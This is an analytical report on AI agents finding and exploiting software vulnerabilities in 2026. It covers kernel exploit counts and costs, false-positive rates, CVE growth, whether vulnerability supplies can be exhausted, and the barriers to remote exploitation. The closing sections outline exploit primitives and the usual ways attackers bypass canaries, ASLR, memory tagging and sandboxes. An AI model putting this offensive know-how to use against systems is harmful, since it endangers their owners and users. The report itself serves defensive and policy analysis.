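The run produced 2,308 candidates, and the agents reproduced 1,724 of them (75%) within 30 hours. They wrote 948 working local privilege escalation exploits (equal to 55% of the number of reproduced flaws) and 291 proofs of concept that leaked information. In June OpenAI had reported 24 such escalation exploits from an earlier model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, so the count rose about fortyfold in four months. Much of the increase probably came from the pipeline, which turned the earlier work into a mass search. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* also reports that stronger models found more vulnerabilities.

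*AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the 948 flaws are distinct. Counting crashes instead could inflate the total, because one mistake can crash a program in dozens of ways. People were already discussing a third of the flaws publicly, according to *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* (Fadilpašić, 2026).

All 948 exploits require an account on the machine, or some other way of running code there, because the agents searched the code that low-privileged users can reach, and an exploit counted as a success if it made such a user an administrator. A search for exploits that work over the network without such access would have started with different code and used a different test.

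Local programs also have many more ways to attack the kernel than remote attackers do. A program already running on the machine can make hundreds of kinds of system call in any order, arrange the kernel's memory to its advantage, observe the results and try again. A remote attacker can usually reach only a small part of the kernel: the code that handles network packets, plus any file-sharing service that runs inside the kernel if the owner has switched it on.

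This part of the kernel still contains flaws. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 model found one in the kernel's server for SMB, a file-sharing protocol (Heelan, *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*). Claude Code later found a 23-year-old mistake in the kernel's server for NFS, another file-sharing protocol. So the October run doesn't measure r, the reachable share from the formula above, for the Linux kernel. Some of the 948 flaws might also be reachable over the network, but nobody has published a count.

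### What a finding costs

The October run cost $1,213,430 at OpenAI's prices for using its models. The Hacker News reports OpenAI's figure of $1,279 per exploit, but the cost per result depends heavily on what counts as a result.

| Result | Number | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaw | 2,308 | $526 |
| Reproduced flaw | 1,724 | $704 |
| Local privilege escalation exploit | 948 | $1,280 |
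| The same, leaving out the third already under public discussion | about 632 | about $1,920 |
| Remote exploit | none sought | no price |

A maintainer who wants to repair the kernel might reasonably use the second row, since a reproduced flaw deserves a fix whether or not anyone can exploit it. The fourth row is the right one for estimating the price of a new zero-day. All the figures include the cost of finding the flaws and of writing patches, though an attacker would skip the patches. The price of about $2,000 for each Windows exploit in Xiao and colleagues' tests did not include finding the flaws, because their model started from flaws with known patches. This suggests that exploits got cheaper between the two experiments, although Windows may be harder or easier to exploit than Linux.

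A thousand runs of the OpenBSD search cost under $20,000 in total, and the run that found the serious flaw cost under $50. The search also produced "several dozen" other findings. If that means about 50, the average finding cost around $400. The cost of a finding can therefore be put at $50, $400 or $20,000. The $20,000 figure is the fairest, but it is still a poor estimate of what it costs to find a flaw that serious, because it rests on one success.

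Suppose every $20 run had the same independent chance, p, of finding the crash. The expected cost of finding it would then be $20/p. One success in a thousand runs is compatible with any p from about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180 (the 95% confidence interval), so the expected cost could be anywhere from $3,600 to $790,000. This calculation is only a rough guide, because the real runs examined different files and so had different chances. The kernel run's average doesn't have such wide uncertainty, because it covers 948 successes and would change little if a few of them had failed.

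Published prices also come mostly from searches that worked. If five teams each spend $20,000 on a different program, and only one finds a serious flaw and publishes, the price appears to be $20,000. Someone planning a sixth search should expect to pay about $100,000 per serious flaw, because that is what the five teams spent in total to find one. Results also depend heavily on the choice of target. Carlini and colleagues spent roughly $10,000 on several hundred runs against FFmpeg and found several important flaws, while the curl search found nothing above low severity.

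The total also omits another large cost, people's time. OpenAI's researchers review every exploit and patch before reporting it, and the model charges don't include their salaries. If each review took four hours at $100 an hour (both figures are invented), reviewing 948 exploits would cost $379,200, or $400 each, which would raise the price of an exploit by about 31%. Maintainers then have to understand the report, test the patch and release it, usually without any money from the searcher's budget. The total also excludes the cost of developing the pipeline and training the model.

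Human review can delay the work as well as add to its cost. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years*, which covers Carlini's earlier work on the kernel, describes hundreds more potential bugs that he could not yet report because a person had to check them first. Searchers who find flaws faster than they can check them gain little from a cheaper model. This limit affects attackers less, because they can stop checking once they have one working exploit.

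AI has also reduced the labour needed to set up a search. According to OpenAI's *patch the planet*, engineers at the security firm Trail of Bits used GPT-5.5-Cyber to build a fuzzing laboratory with dozens of entry points in less than a day. They estimated that this would have taken at least several weeks by hand. The engineers still set the objectives and refined the instructions.

The price of using the model will probably keep falling. Lbath and colleagues assume that the cost of a validated finding will eventually fall by a factor of 4.7 each year, the rate Epoch AI reports for a fixed level of AI performance two years after its debut. At that rate, an exploit that cost $1,280 in October 2026 would cost about $270 a year later and $58 a year after that. Review would then account for most of the total cost unless it got cheaper too. The projection is for flaws of a fixed difficulty, so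 it could be too optimistic if the easier ones disappear first, which depends on how many remain.

### False positives

A false report takes almost no effort to send, but a maintainer may need hours to refute it. Lbath and colleagues note that only about 5% of the reports curl received in 2025 proved valid. In July 2025, lead maintainer Daniel Stenberg complained about "slop", plausible-looking reports that people had generated with AI and evidently not checked. Curl paid rewards for valid reports, so even a report with a small chance of being right could be worth sending. The project ended its rewards in January 2026.

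By October, Stenberg was describing many high-quality reports, mostly about flaws of low or medium severity. Better models are the obvious explanation, but ending the rewards also removed the main reason to send in guesses, and curl's experience alone can't separate the two effects. The 5% figure covers everything that strangers chose to send, including reports from people who had simply asked a chatbot, so it is not the error rate of any particular tool. In a more recent programme, maintainers of wolfSSL, an encryption library, have confirmed 97% of the reports.

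Precision, the share of reports that are correct, depends on the fraction π of examined pieces of code that contain a flaw, the probability d that the tool flags a flawed piece, and the probability f that it flags a piece without a flaw.

precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

The best model in Dahiya and colleagues' tests had a false-alarm rate of 15%. If a tool with that rate also caught 90% of flawed functions, and it scanned a million functions of which 1,000 had a serious flaw, it would flag 900 flawed functions and about 150,000 harmless ones. Its precision would be 0.6%, so a maintainer would have to read about 170 reports to find one real flaw.

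Suppose the tool's reports also had to pass a test that every real flaw passes but only one false alarm in a thousand does, such as crashing the program under a memory-error detector. About 150 false alarms would remain alongside the 900 real flaws, and precision would rise to 86% with no change in the tool's judgement. This is probably the main reason precision rose so much once agents could run the code, and why it is highest for memory errors. Carlini and colleagues had not found any false positives in FFmpeg, where the detector determined whether each finding was real.

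Precision also falls as code gets cleaner. If previous audits have left only 100 flawed functions in the million, the same tool with the same test reports 90 real flaws and about 150 false ones, a precision of 38%. This may explain why four of Mythos Preview's five reports on curl were false, even though outside firms confirmed 90.6% of its findings overall. However, five reports are too few to calculate a rate from. Epoch AI adds that curl's maintainers thought there were few false positives, and four isn't many to read.

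Filtering out weak reports before measuring precision can also raise it. In the process that Carlini and colleagues described in April, a second agent discarded dubious or trivial reports, and human reviewers saw only the most severe of the rest. If the 1,752 assessed findings came through the same process, 90.6% is the precision of the model plus its filters, and the first agents' guesses were wrong more often. The kernel run provides some evidence about that earlier stage, since a quarter of its candidates failed to reproduce, though some of those may be real flaws that the agents couldn't trigger.

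The people who receive the reports care only about how accurate the final reports are, and the best systems are now about as accurate as human experts. Lbath and colleagues report that a security firm confirmed 96% of the findings from Aikido Attack, a publicly available commercial agent. But even a small error rate produces many false reports when the total is large. By early November 2026, Anthropic had sent maintainers 3,216 reports directly, as well as 1,871 that an outside firm had reviewed. If 9.4% of the direct reports were wrong, as in the assessed sample, maintainers received about 300 false ones.

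### What public records show about 2026

The public list of vulnerabilities has grown, as we would expect if automated searches find this much. In a survey led by the US standards agency NIST, Lbath and colleagues found 2.3 times as many CVE records in the first ten months of 2026 as in the same months of 2025. The monthly count rose from 4,302 in January to 16,949 in October, and every class of vulnerability contributed to the growth.

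Severity ratings also rose. In 2025, 46% of scored records were rated High or Critical, compared with 56% from July to October 2026. A change in who issues records could produce such a rise, so Lbath and colleagues recalculated the shares using the 2025 mix of issuers. The adjusted share was 38% in 2023, 42% in 2024, 46% in 2025 and 57% in the latest period. The share was therefore already rising before the AI surge, but the rise has become considerably faster.

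These ratings measure potential damage, so a High rating doesn't mean that attackers are likely to use the flaw. Google's threat analysts apply a stricter test. The Hacker News reports that they classed 131 of 5,045 disclosures in January as high-risk (2.6%), and 350 of 10,740 in August (3.3%). The monthly number of high-risk flaws therefore nearly tripled, but they are still a small part of the total.

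Few vulnerability records list an AI system as the finder. There were 268 such records in 2025 and 2,290 in the first ten months of 2026, and they made up between 2.4% and 2.8% of all records in each quarter of 2026. By this count, they account for only about 4% of the increase of 50,111 records. But 57% of the year's records list no finder, and people who use AI agents often give only their own names. Lbath and colleagues treat the figure as a lower bound.

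Past growth gives a rough upper limit on how much of the increase AI could explain. From 2019 to 2025, the records that vendors and projects issued for their own software never grew by more than 1.3 times in a year. If all records had grown at that rate, 2026 would have had about 51,500 by October instead of 89,749. On this assumption, AI could account for at most the remaining 38,000 or so, about three-quarters of the increase. Its share would be smaller if records from outside researchers, which had been growing faster than the vendors' own, had kept up their pace.

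Several findings suggest that AI does explain a large part of the remainder:

- Records that vendors and projects issued for their own software rose 2.8 times, while those from third parties such as researchers and reward programmes rose 1.6 times. Vendors always had their own source code, so something else must have changed, and AI agents that work best with source code are a likely candidate. A company searching its own code also has little reason to credit the tool.
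- At 21 organisations that Epoch AI tracked, High and Critical vulnerabilities exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May, just as Mythos Preview became available.
- Finders who had never received credit before earned 70% of the credits in 2026, up from 51% in 2025. That share had been falling since 2022. An influx of newcomers is what one would expect if the work now needs less expertise.

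Other findings suggest that AI may not be the only cause. Two-thirds of the increase came from six issuers: GitHub, VulnCheck, Oracle, the Linux kernel, Chrome and Microsoft. An issuer's count can change because its practices change, even if the software stays the same. Since 2024, for instance, the kernel's maintainers have given a CVE identifier to almost any bug fix that might affect security. The share of records that name an AI finder also stayed flat during 2026, while the monthly total nearly quadrupled. If AI was driving the growth and people credited it as often as before, that share should have risen. Perhaps people credited it less often as it became an ordinary tool, but there is no direct evidence of this.

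The severity figures are not very informative either. Records that name an AI finder are about as likely to have a High or Critical rating as other records from the same issuers. This could mean that AI is not causing the rise in severity, or that AI also found many of the flaws in the comparison group.

AI probably accounts for more than half of the increase, given the timing and the growth in vendors' own records. This is a judgement, because the records are also consistent with a much smaller share or a somewhat larger one. The estimate combines the effects of all kinds of AI and the money spent on running them, so it doesn't support claims about any particular model.

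The records also lag behind the searches. Anthropic, for instance, allows up to 135 days after a report before it publishes the details. The records omit flaws that a search has found but nobody has disclosed, and any that attackers have found and kept secret.

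## Can the supply of vulnerabilities run out?

Fixing five flaws in a program halves the number left for attackers to find if the program has ten, but barely changes it if the program has 10,000. Researchers have argued for two decades about which case is closer to ordinary software. The answer matters more now that automated searches find flaws by the thousand, because those searches may be using up a backlog or may keep finding flaws for as long as somebody pays to run them.

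### Sparse or plentiful

In 2014 Americans were debating whether their government should keep the software flaws it found secret, for use against other countries, or have them fixed. The security writer Bruce Schneier pointed out in *Disclosing vs. Hoarding Vulnerabilities* (2014) that the answer depends on how many flaws there are. If flaws are sparse, each fix removes one that an adversary may also have found. If they are plentiful, American and Chinese searchers will mostly find different ones, and fixing the American finds won't make it appreciably harder to find others.

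Schneier thought that flaws were plentiful but some were much easier to find than others. Fixing an easy-to-find flaw still helps, because someone else is likely to find it soon. Heartbleed, a flaw in a widely used encryption library, went unnoticed for two years until two researchers independently found it within two days of each other.

The security analyst Dan Geer discussed this question that August in a talk at the Black Hat conference, which Kill Screen reproduces. He argued that removing one flaw out of six is a real improvement, while removing one out of 6,000 has "no detectable value". Geer proposed that the US government offer ten times any competing bid for every flaw on the market and publish them all, which would make its rivals' stockpiles worthless. This would work only if flaws are scarce enough to buy up, as Geer believed they were. If they are not, the programme would only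 raise costs for taxpayers and software suppliers. He said software written by machines might change the analysis, but he could not say in which direction.

Market prices don't settle whether the supply of vulnerabilities can run out. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) reports that one broker offered $5 million to $7 million for an iPhone zero-day in 2024. But at those prices the buyer expects an exclusive, reliable chain of exploits that works on current phones. Such chains can be scarce even if individual flaws are common.

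*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (Spring, 2023) concludes that the supply is essentially unlimited, based partly on Rice's theorem. But the theorem does not imply that any particular program has an unlimited number of flaws. One repair can also remove a whole family of failures, as when a single length check stops every input that is too long.

Spring's better argument rests on the definition of a vulnerability. Whether a behaviour counts as one depends on a security policy, and policies differ and change. For example, a DNS server, which translates website names into network addresses, may answer queries from anyone on the internet. That is correct if the operator offers a public service, but a vulnerability if the server is meant only for one office. An organisation can therefore acquire a vulnerability by changing its policy, even if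 its code stays the same. This is a good reason to think the number of vulnerabilities will never reach zero. It does not show that fixing flaws achieves little, since the remaining ones may be much harder to find.

### Looking for signs of depletion

If searchers are using up the flaws in a particular version of a program, they should find fewer each year as it ages. The simplest model assumes that every remaining flaw is equally likely to be the next one found. The rate of discovery at age t is then

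N × b × e^(−bt)

where N is the number of flaws at release and b is the rate at which searchers find the remaining ones.

Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2005), looked for this decline in a US government database of vulnerabilities as of May 2003. Four operating systems (Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0) had between 39 and 111 known flaws each, and none showed a significant downward trend. Rescorla then grouped 1,391 flaws from a wider range of programs by the year programmers introduced them. Of the groups from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline.

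Pooling all 1,391 flaws did produce a decline, but it was partly an artefact, because a program released in 2000 could not yet have a five-year-old flaw. Even with this bias, the fitted curves imply that searchers took between 2.3 and 2.8 years to find half of the flaws. (Rescorla's text gives 2.5 years in one place and 3.5 in another.) One of the curves also implies that there were only about 1,520 flaws in total, of which searchers had already found more than 90%. That is hard to believe, given that the 27-year-old flaw Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD, one of the systems in the data, was already there in 2003.

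Rescorla concluded that finding and publishing flaws might not be worth the effort. The main weakness of this argument is that the data do not measure how hard people were looking. If more people search each year, a steady number of discoveries could hide a shrinking supply. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, examined 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla's software and found that the number of people committing security fixes changed in proportion to the number of fixes. Such counts may therefore reflect the available labour as much as the supply of flaws.

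In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter studied only OpenBSD, across fifteen versions and seven and a half years. Code that predated the study and had not changed since made up 61% of the lines, and flaws present at the start accounted for 62% of those reported. People reported these old flaws at a rate that fell significantly, though slowly. The median one survived for at least 2.6 years. OpenBSD's developers audit their code unusually thoroughly, so this is closer to a best case than to an average. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, later extended the data to 2020 and added nine years of Firefox. Both programs became less vulnerable over time, although current developers did not necessarily write more secure code than their predecessors.

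Mozilla then credited Mythos Preview with identifying 271 bugs for Firefox 150, and rated 180 of them high severity. Pesoli and colleagues report that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs from all sources in April 2026. Some of these were no doubt in code written after 2020. But the number is large enough to suggest that the earlier decline was only in the flaws that people and fuzzers could find at the time, and that there were many others they could not find.

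Data on the age of flaws support this. In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (2022), Nikolaos Alexopoulos and colleagues used the version histories of large open-source projects to estimate when programmers introduced each flaw. The dates are unreliable for individual flaws but accurate on average over a large sample. Flaws lasted about four years on average, with project averages ranging from about two years in Chromium, the basis of Chrome, to about seven in OpenSSL, the library that had the Heartbleed flaw. True lifetimes are probably longer, because the data exclude flaws that nobody has found yet.

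### Estimating the total from duplicates

When two teams search the same program, the overlap between their findings gives an estimate of the total. Suppose one team finds 100 flaws and another, working independently, finds 80, of which 20 are also on the first team's list. The second team has found 20% of the first team's flaws. If it has found 20% of all flaws too, then its 80 are a fifth of the total, which must be 400. This method is called capture-recapture, and biologists use it to count fish by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many turn up in the next catch. With n₁ and n₂ for the two catches and m for the overlap,

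N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

The two teams have found 160 different flaws between them, so an estimated 240 remain.

The estimate is too low if some flaws are easier to find than others. Suppose the program has 20 flaws so obvious that both teams find all of them, and another 5,000 that are hard to find. The first team finds 80 of the hard ones and the second finds 60, so by chance both find about one of the same hard flaws (80 × 60 / 5,000). The overlap is about 21, and the formula gives about 380 flaws when the true number is 5,020.

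Teams that look in different places produce the opposite error, because the small overlap in their findings makes the total look larger than it is. A reader commenting on Schneier's *How Many Vulnerabilities Are there in Software?* (2015) suggested that if attackers and defenders use methods that find different flaws, defenders could remove a large share of the total without removing any of the ones attackers find.

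Researchers can also measure the overlap over time, as a rediscovery rate. Lbath and colleagues cite a 2017 study by RAND, a research institute, of a private stockpile of zero-days. It estimated that outsiders find about 5.7% of such flaws each year. If outsiders found 5.7% of the initial supply of vulnerabilities each year, the supply would last more than 17 years. It would last even longer if each year's search found less than the last, as would be expected. The Cipher Brief's *The Zero Day Dilemma* reported the estimate as a reason for a government not to rush to tell vendors about its zero-days.

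Other estimates are higher. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris examined more than 4,300 flaws, also in 2017, and estimated that someone else independently found 15% to 20% of them within a year. Rescorla's pooled data imply a rate of at most 22%. These rates would leave about five to seven years' worth of flaws. Differences between the samples probably explain much of the gap. RAND's flaws came from a stockpile, which holds flaws that others have missed, while Herr and colleagues looked at popular programs such as Chrome and Firefox, which many people search with similar tools.

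Duplicates seem to have become more common in 2026. About a third of the 948 Linux kernel flaws that OpenAI's agents exploited in October were already under public discussion. By the logic of capture-recapture, this would suggest that the public had found about a third of all flaws of this kind. Estimating the total would also require a count of comparable flaws under public discussion. The true total would be larger than this method implies if the public and OpenAI both found the easy flaws first, and smaller if the agents searched many places that nobody else was looking at. The maintainers of dnsmasq, a small program in many home routers, fixed six flaws in one release. Another OpenAI tool, Codex Security, independently identified the code patterns behind four of them, but six flaws are too few for an estimate.

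In May Christopher Robinson, chief security architect at the Open Source Security Foundation, told The Register that roughly 30% of reported Linux security bugs were duplicates and blamed AI, according to *AI eyes scanning for bugs create a worrisome Linux security trend*. Suppose that people had been sending in reports at random from a pool of N equally findable flaws. After R reports, they would have found about

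N × (1 − e^(−R/N))

different flaws. This equals 70% of R when R is about 0.76N, and by then they would have found 53% of the pool. Taken literally, people had therefore already found half of the available Linux flaws. It is more likely that many people with similar models kept finding the same easy ones. OpenAI's run five months later still produced about 630 exploitable flaws that nobody was discussing in public.

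The best-known collision of the year is weak evidence that the rediscovery rate has risen. In October three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, within six weeks. Lbath and colleagues note that attackers tried to exploit it before the agreed publication date. At RAND's rate, the chance that two more parties would find a given flaw within six weeks of the first is about 1 in 44,000. But the CVE list gained 89,749 records in the first ten months of 2026, and if each of those flaws had that chance, we would expect about two such coincidences.

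The calculation assumes that the finders were independent, but they may not have been. A new model or a recent discussion can make the same flaw easy for everyone to find at once, which may be why two people found Heartbleed in the same week. An average rediscovery rate can therefore badly understate the risk for a flaw that common tools have just become able to find.

### The rising cost of the next flaw

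In *Fuzzing: On the exponential cost of vulnerability discovery* (2020), Marcel Böhme and Brandon Falk measured how adding machines affects the search for flaws. They ran two fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. With twice as many machines, a fuzzer finds the same flaws in half the time. But for every few additional flaws they want to find in the same time, testers have to multiply the number of machines again.

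Suppose a fuzzer hits one flaw once per machine-day on average, another once every two machine-days, another once every four, and so on. One machine running for a day finds one or two flaws. With 32 machines the expected number is about six, with 1,024 it is 11, and with a million it is 21. Each doubling of the number of machines adds about one flaw, because the next-rarest flaw becomes likely to be found within the day.

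Finding a flaw that others have already found takes much less computing power than finding a new one. A flaw that would take one machine almost three years to find takes 1,024 machines only a day. Adding machines therefore helps late starters, including attackers, to catch up with others but not to get far ahead.

The pattern depends on how difficult the flaws are. If there were many more hard flaws than easy ones, each doubling would yield more than the last. Böhme and Falk observed that each doubling yielded roughly the same number of new flaws across many real programs, which suggests that the example is roughly right for fuzzers.

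Their result assumes that the search method stays the same. A fuzzer that runs 1,000 times faster would be equivalent to 1,000 times as many machines, so in the example it would find about ten more flaws. A language model instead makes some flaws, such as FFmpeg's slice-counter flaw, vastly easier to find and others no easier. This changes which flaws are easiest to find, and earlier searches have not found the newly easy ones. As the model finds those, returns should diminish again until a better model makes other flaws easier to find.

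Carlini and colleagues saw twice as many mild crashes per run with Mythos Preview as with older models, which fits this account. This isn't conclusive, because they did not report how many crashes further runs of the older models would have added.

Falling prices can also offset the rising cost. In the example, each flaw costs twice as much to find as the one before. If the price of a given search falls by a factor of 4.7 each year, as Epoch AI's figures suggest, a fixed budget can cover about 2.2 more doublings each year, or about two more flaws. Exponentially falling prices can therefore let a searcher keep finding new flaws at a steady rate. Finding them faster would require a better model or more spending.

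### New flaws replace old ones

Programmers keep adding flaws while others remove them. Suppose they add 100 a year to a product, and searchers find and repair 10% of the existing ones each year. The number of flaws will settle at 1,000, since 10% of 1,000 is 100. If a better tool then raises the share repaired each year to 50%, searchers will find 500 flaws in the first year, 300 in the second, 200 in the third and 150 in the fourth, and the annual number will gradually return to 100. The product will end up with about 200 flaws instead of 1,000.

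More generally, the number of remaining flaws settles at a/h, where a is the number that programmers add each year and h is the share of existing flaws that searchers remove each year. Better searching increases h and can make the supply very small, but the supply can run out only if programmers stop adding flaws. In this model, findings also surge after each large improvement in tools, then decline even though flaws remain.

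Estimates of how many vulnerabilities new code adds are rough. In different versions of OpenBSD, Ozment and Schechter counted between 0 and 0.033 reported flaws per thousand lines of new or changed code, and they expected the numbers to rise as people found more. At the upper figure, a million new lines would add 33 reported flaws. Most projects take less care than OpenBSD, so they probably add more flaws per line.

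AI-written code could considerably increase the inflow of new vulnerabilities. Schneier, in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (2026), describes programs that people have a model write on demand and may throw away after use. At present these programs generally have many vulnerabilities, because models still write insecure code and the people asking for it often don't understand security. If AI leads people to produce ten times as much code, the average number of flaws per line will have to fall to a tenth of its current level to keep the inflow the same.

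Not all of these flaws will matter to attackers. An outsider usually has no copy of a program generated for a single office, and a program that exists for an afternoon is a poor target. But people will keep and share some of these programs. Schneier also expects developers to use AI to search their code before they release it, which could leave new software with no flaws that are easy to find. The effect on the total is therefore uncertain, and Geer said much the same about machine-written software in 2014.

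Some fixes also fail. In a study of 4,080 security fixes cited by Lbath and colleagues, about 7% did not fully remove the vulnerability. If later fixes fail equally often, removing 100 flaws for good takes about 108 fixes, so incomplete fixes alone slow the process only slightly. Fixes that introduce new flaws would be worse. On one benchmark, a language model working without an agent framework introduced vulnerabilities when asked to repair software. OpenAI's Defense Factory, a production system that writes patches for partner organisations, has had only 0.53% of its fixes rolled back. That figure may miss incomplete fixes, because people undo a fix when they notice that it has broken something, and they may not notice that it has left part of the flaw in place.

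### Reducing the inflow

Besides finding flaws one at a time, developers can reduce their number by writing code in a memory-safe language such as Rust, in which the compiler and built-in checks prevent most memory errors. Google has used Rust for a growing share of Android's new code. Memory errors fell from 76% of the Android platform's vulnerabilities in 2019 to less than 20% in 2025.

A share can fall because other kinds of flaw have become more common, so these percentages do not show how much the number of memory errors fell. If the number of other flaws had stayed the same, memory errors would have had to fall by more than 90%, from 76 for every 24 other flaws to fewer than six. Lbath and colleagues graded the evidence for 15 proposed defences and rated it strong only for memory-safe languages. None of that evidence comes from tests against attackers who use AI.

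Switching to a memory-safe language such as Rust doesn't prevent flaws unrelated to memory, such as a login check that lets the wrong person in. Memory errors can also remain, because Rust programmers can turn off some of the protections in sections they mark as unsafe.

Most of the benefit so far has also come from new code. Huge amounts of old C and C++ code remain in use, and rewriting it is slow. Language models have translated C programs and libraries into safe Rust, but only those with at most a few thousand lines, while the Linux kernel has tens of millions. Deleting unneeded code is sometimes easier. In one experiment, researchers removed between 50% and 85% of the Linux kernel code open to attack by building versions with only the features a particular machine needed. With a language model's help, Anthropic removed a fifth of the code in OpenSSH, a program for remote access, that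 a stranger can reach before logging in.

Machine-checked proofs, such as Anthropic's for parts of 123 libraries, can eliminate flaws entirely, but only the kinds that somebody has specified. A design can also be wrong even if the program implements it perfectly. Lbath and colleagues report from one benchmark that models remain weak at producing a program, its specification and its proof together. Spring notes that verification is easier when developers write the program and proof at the same time than when they verify an existing program, which is another advantage for new code.

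### Will the surge end?

In August 2026, Heather Adkins, who leads security engineering at Google, published a conceptual graph of the surge. Lbath and colleagues count her among the practitioners who expect the surge to end once searchers have gone through existing code. They contrast this view with that of curl's Daniel Stenberg, who wrote "Approaching zero bugs?" in April, and the security engineer Alex Gaynor, who wrote "You can't bug fix your way out of the vulnpocalypse" in July. Both argue that fixing flaws one by one does not converge.

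The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because a surge can end when searchers have worked through the flaws that new tools made easy to find, even as programmers keep adding others. Lbath and colleagues drew partly on the aftermath of earlier waves of fuzzing and auditing to build a scenario in which findings halve every 10 to 24 months after a peak. At that pace, the monthly count would take about three to seven years to fall to a tenth of its peak.

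The monthly number of CVE records was still rising in October, with no sign of a peak. This is weaker evidence of a large supply than it seems, because increasing search effort can keep the count rising until the supply runs short. Suppose there were exactly 100,000 flaws, nobody added more, and searchers found 2% of the remaining flaws in the first month, then 4%, 8%, 16% and 32% in the next four. They would report 2,000 flaws in the first month and more than 23,000 in the fifth, by which time half of the supply would be gone.

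The age of the flaws is more informative. Lbath and colleagues found that between July and October 2026, people reported severe flaws at least ten years old 6 to 11 times as often as in 2025. Most of that increase followed the overall rise in records, but the share of old flaws among records with a known age also rose, by six to nine percentage points. That share should have fallen if searchers had nearly finished with old code. Outside the Linux kernel, only 2% to 3% of records have a known age, so this is good evidence about the kernel but weak evidence about other software.

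Curl is the closest we have to a test of whether a single project can run out of vulnerabilities. Mythos Preview found only one flaw there, a minor one, which suggested that it might. But Stenberg was still receiving many good reports in October, mostly about less severe flaws. Dangerous flaws in curl may be running out even though minor ones are not, but few projects have been examined as closely.

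Most software will probably not run out of vulnerabilities in the next few years. Flaws that models can easily find should become scarce in the most closely watched projects, then more common again, at least for a while, when a better model arrives. Running one fixed model repeatedly on the same code while its maintainers fix what it finds would give a clearer answer. If the supply is small, the number of new flaws per run should fall quickly and most findings should soon be duplicates. The 30% of duplicates among Linux reports in May and the one-third overlap in OpenAI's October run are too different in kind to compare, so they don't show whether this has begun.

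## What stops a vulnerability from becoming a working remote exploit?

Most flaws that automated searches find only crash a program or let an attacker read or change a small piece of memory that should be off limits. To gain control of the machine, the attacker has to combine several such actions and get past protections in the program, the operating system and the processor. This is harder over a network than from an account on the machine.

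### From a crash to control

A program's memory holds both ordinary data and values that control what the program does, such as the address of the code to run next. A memory error makes the program read or overwrite the wrong location in memory. If the attacker can't choose the location or the new value, the program usually ends up with an invalid address and crashes.

Exploit writers need more dependable actions, which they call primitives. Reading any address they choose is one, and writing a value of their choice there is another. Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, divide the work into five steps for V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine:

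1. Make the engine run the faulty code.
2. Trigger the flaw, usually causing a crash.
3. Read and write memory within the region that V8 sets aside for a page's JavaScript objects.
4. Read and write memory anywhere in the process.
5. Control which instruction runs next, and then run code of the attacker's choosing.

When Mythos Preview completed all five steps, it typically finished the third within 60 turns (a turn is one round of thinking plus one use of a tool) but needed between 110 and 200 turns in total.

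A single flaw often gives an attacker only one capability. An attacker who can write anywhere in the Linux kernel's memory can do little without knowing where things are stored, and Linux loads the kernel at a random address each time the machine starts. The attacker therefore also needs a flaw that reveals an address. Carlini and colleagues report nearly a dozen working exploits in which Mythos Preview combined two, three or four Linux kernel flaws. In one case, it gave an ordinary user administrator access by using one flaw to learn the kernel's location, another to read an important data structure, and a third to write to memory that the kernel had already released.

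Some flaws can't give an attacker control on their own. In *ExploitGym*, Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) collected 898 real flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. They told Epoch AI that they think 60% to 70% of these permit code execution when the main protections are off. If so, the other 30% to 40% don't permit it even then, however skilled the attacker is, unless they are combined with another flaw.

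It is hard to tell from a crash alone whether a flaw can be exploited. One of the V8 flaws in ExploitGym crashed only a test version of the engine, while the version people use reported a harmless error. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found another way to trigger the flaw and eventually ran its own code in the version people use. Several protections were off, and the model failed when Wang and colleagues turned them on.

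Attackers can exploit flaws in a program's logic, such as the login bypasses that Mythos Preview found, without any of this work. They gain control without corrupting memory, so protections against memory errors don't detect the attack.

### What the main protections block

Each of the common protections against memory errors blocks a particular step.

| Protection | What it blocks | How attackers get past it |
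|---|---|---|
| Stack canary: a secret value next to the address where a function will return | Overwriting that address unnoticed, because the program checks the secret first and stops if it has changed | Learning the secret, or finding a write that skips over it |
| Randomised memory layout (ASLR, or KASLR for the kernel) | Knowing in advance where code and data are | Finding a flaw that reveals an address, or guessing |
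| Non-executable data | Running instructions that the attacker sent as data | Reusing pieces of code already in the program |
| Control-flow checks | Jumping to places where the program would never normally go | Using only the jumps that the checks allow, or changing data instead |
| Memory tagging: matching labels on each block of memory and on the addresses that refer to it | Using an address to reach a block with a different label | Learning or guessing the label |
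| Sandbox | Reaching the rest of the machine from a program that the attacker controls | Exploiting a flaw in the sandbox or in the operating system beneath it |

The protections reinforce each other. For example, non-executable data forces the attacker to reuse existing code, and a randomised layout hides where that code is.

Canaries, randomised layouts and memory tags all rely on secrets, so their strength depends on how many values an attacker would have to try and what happens after a wrong guess. A canary on 64-bit Linux usually has 56 random bits, too many to guess outright. Linux on a typical PC chooses among about 500 positions for the kernel, so a blind guess is right about 0.2% of the time, and a wrong one will probably crash the machine. Arm's memory tags have four bits, so a random tag matches one time in 16.

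Chrome has two sandboxes that help contain a flaw in V8, its JavaScript engine. The V8 sandbox keeps JavaScript objects in one region of memory, so the flaw doesn't immediately expose the rest of the process. The browser's sandbox confines the whole process, which limits what it can do to the computer.

### Why remote attacks are harder

Models struggle to exploit the Linux kernel even when they can already run a program on the machine, and Wang and colleagues give several reasons. All programs share the kernel's pool of memory, so other activity on the machine disturbs the memory layout the attacker needs. Many kernel flaws depend on timing that the attacker can't fully control. An exploit for one version may fail on another, and a crash leaves little information about what went wrong.

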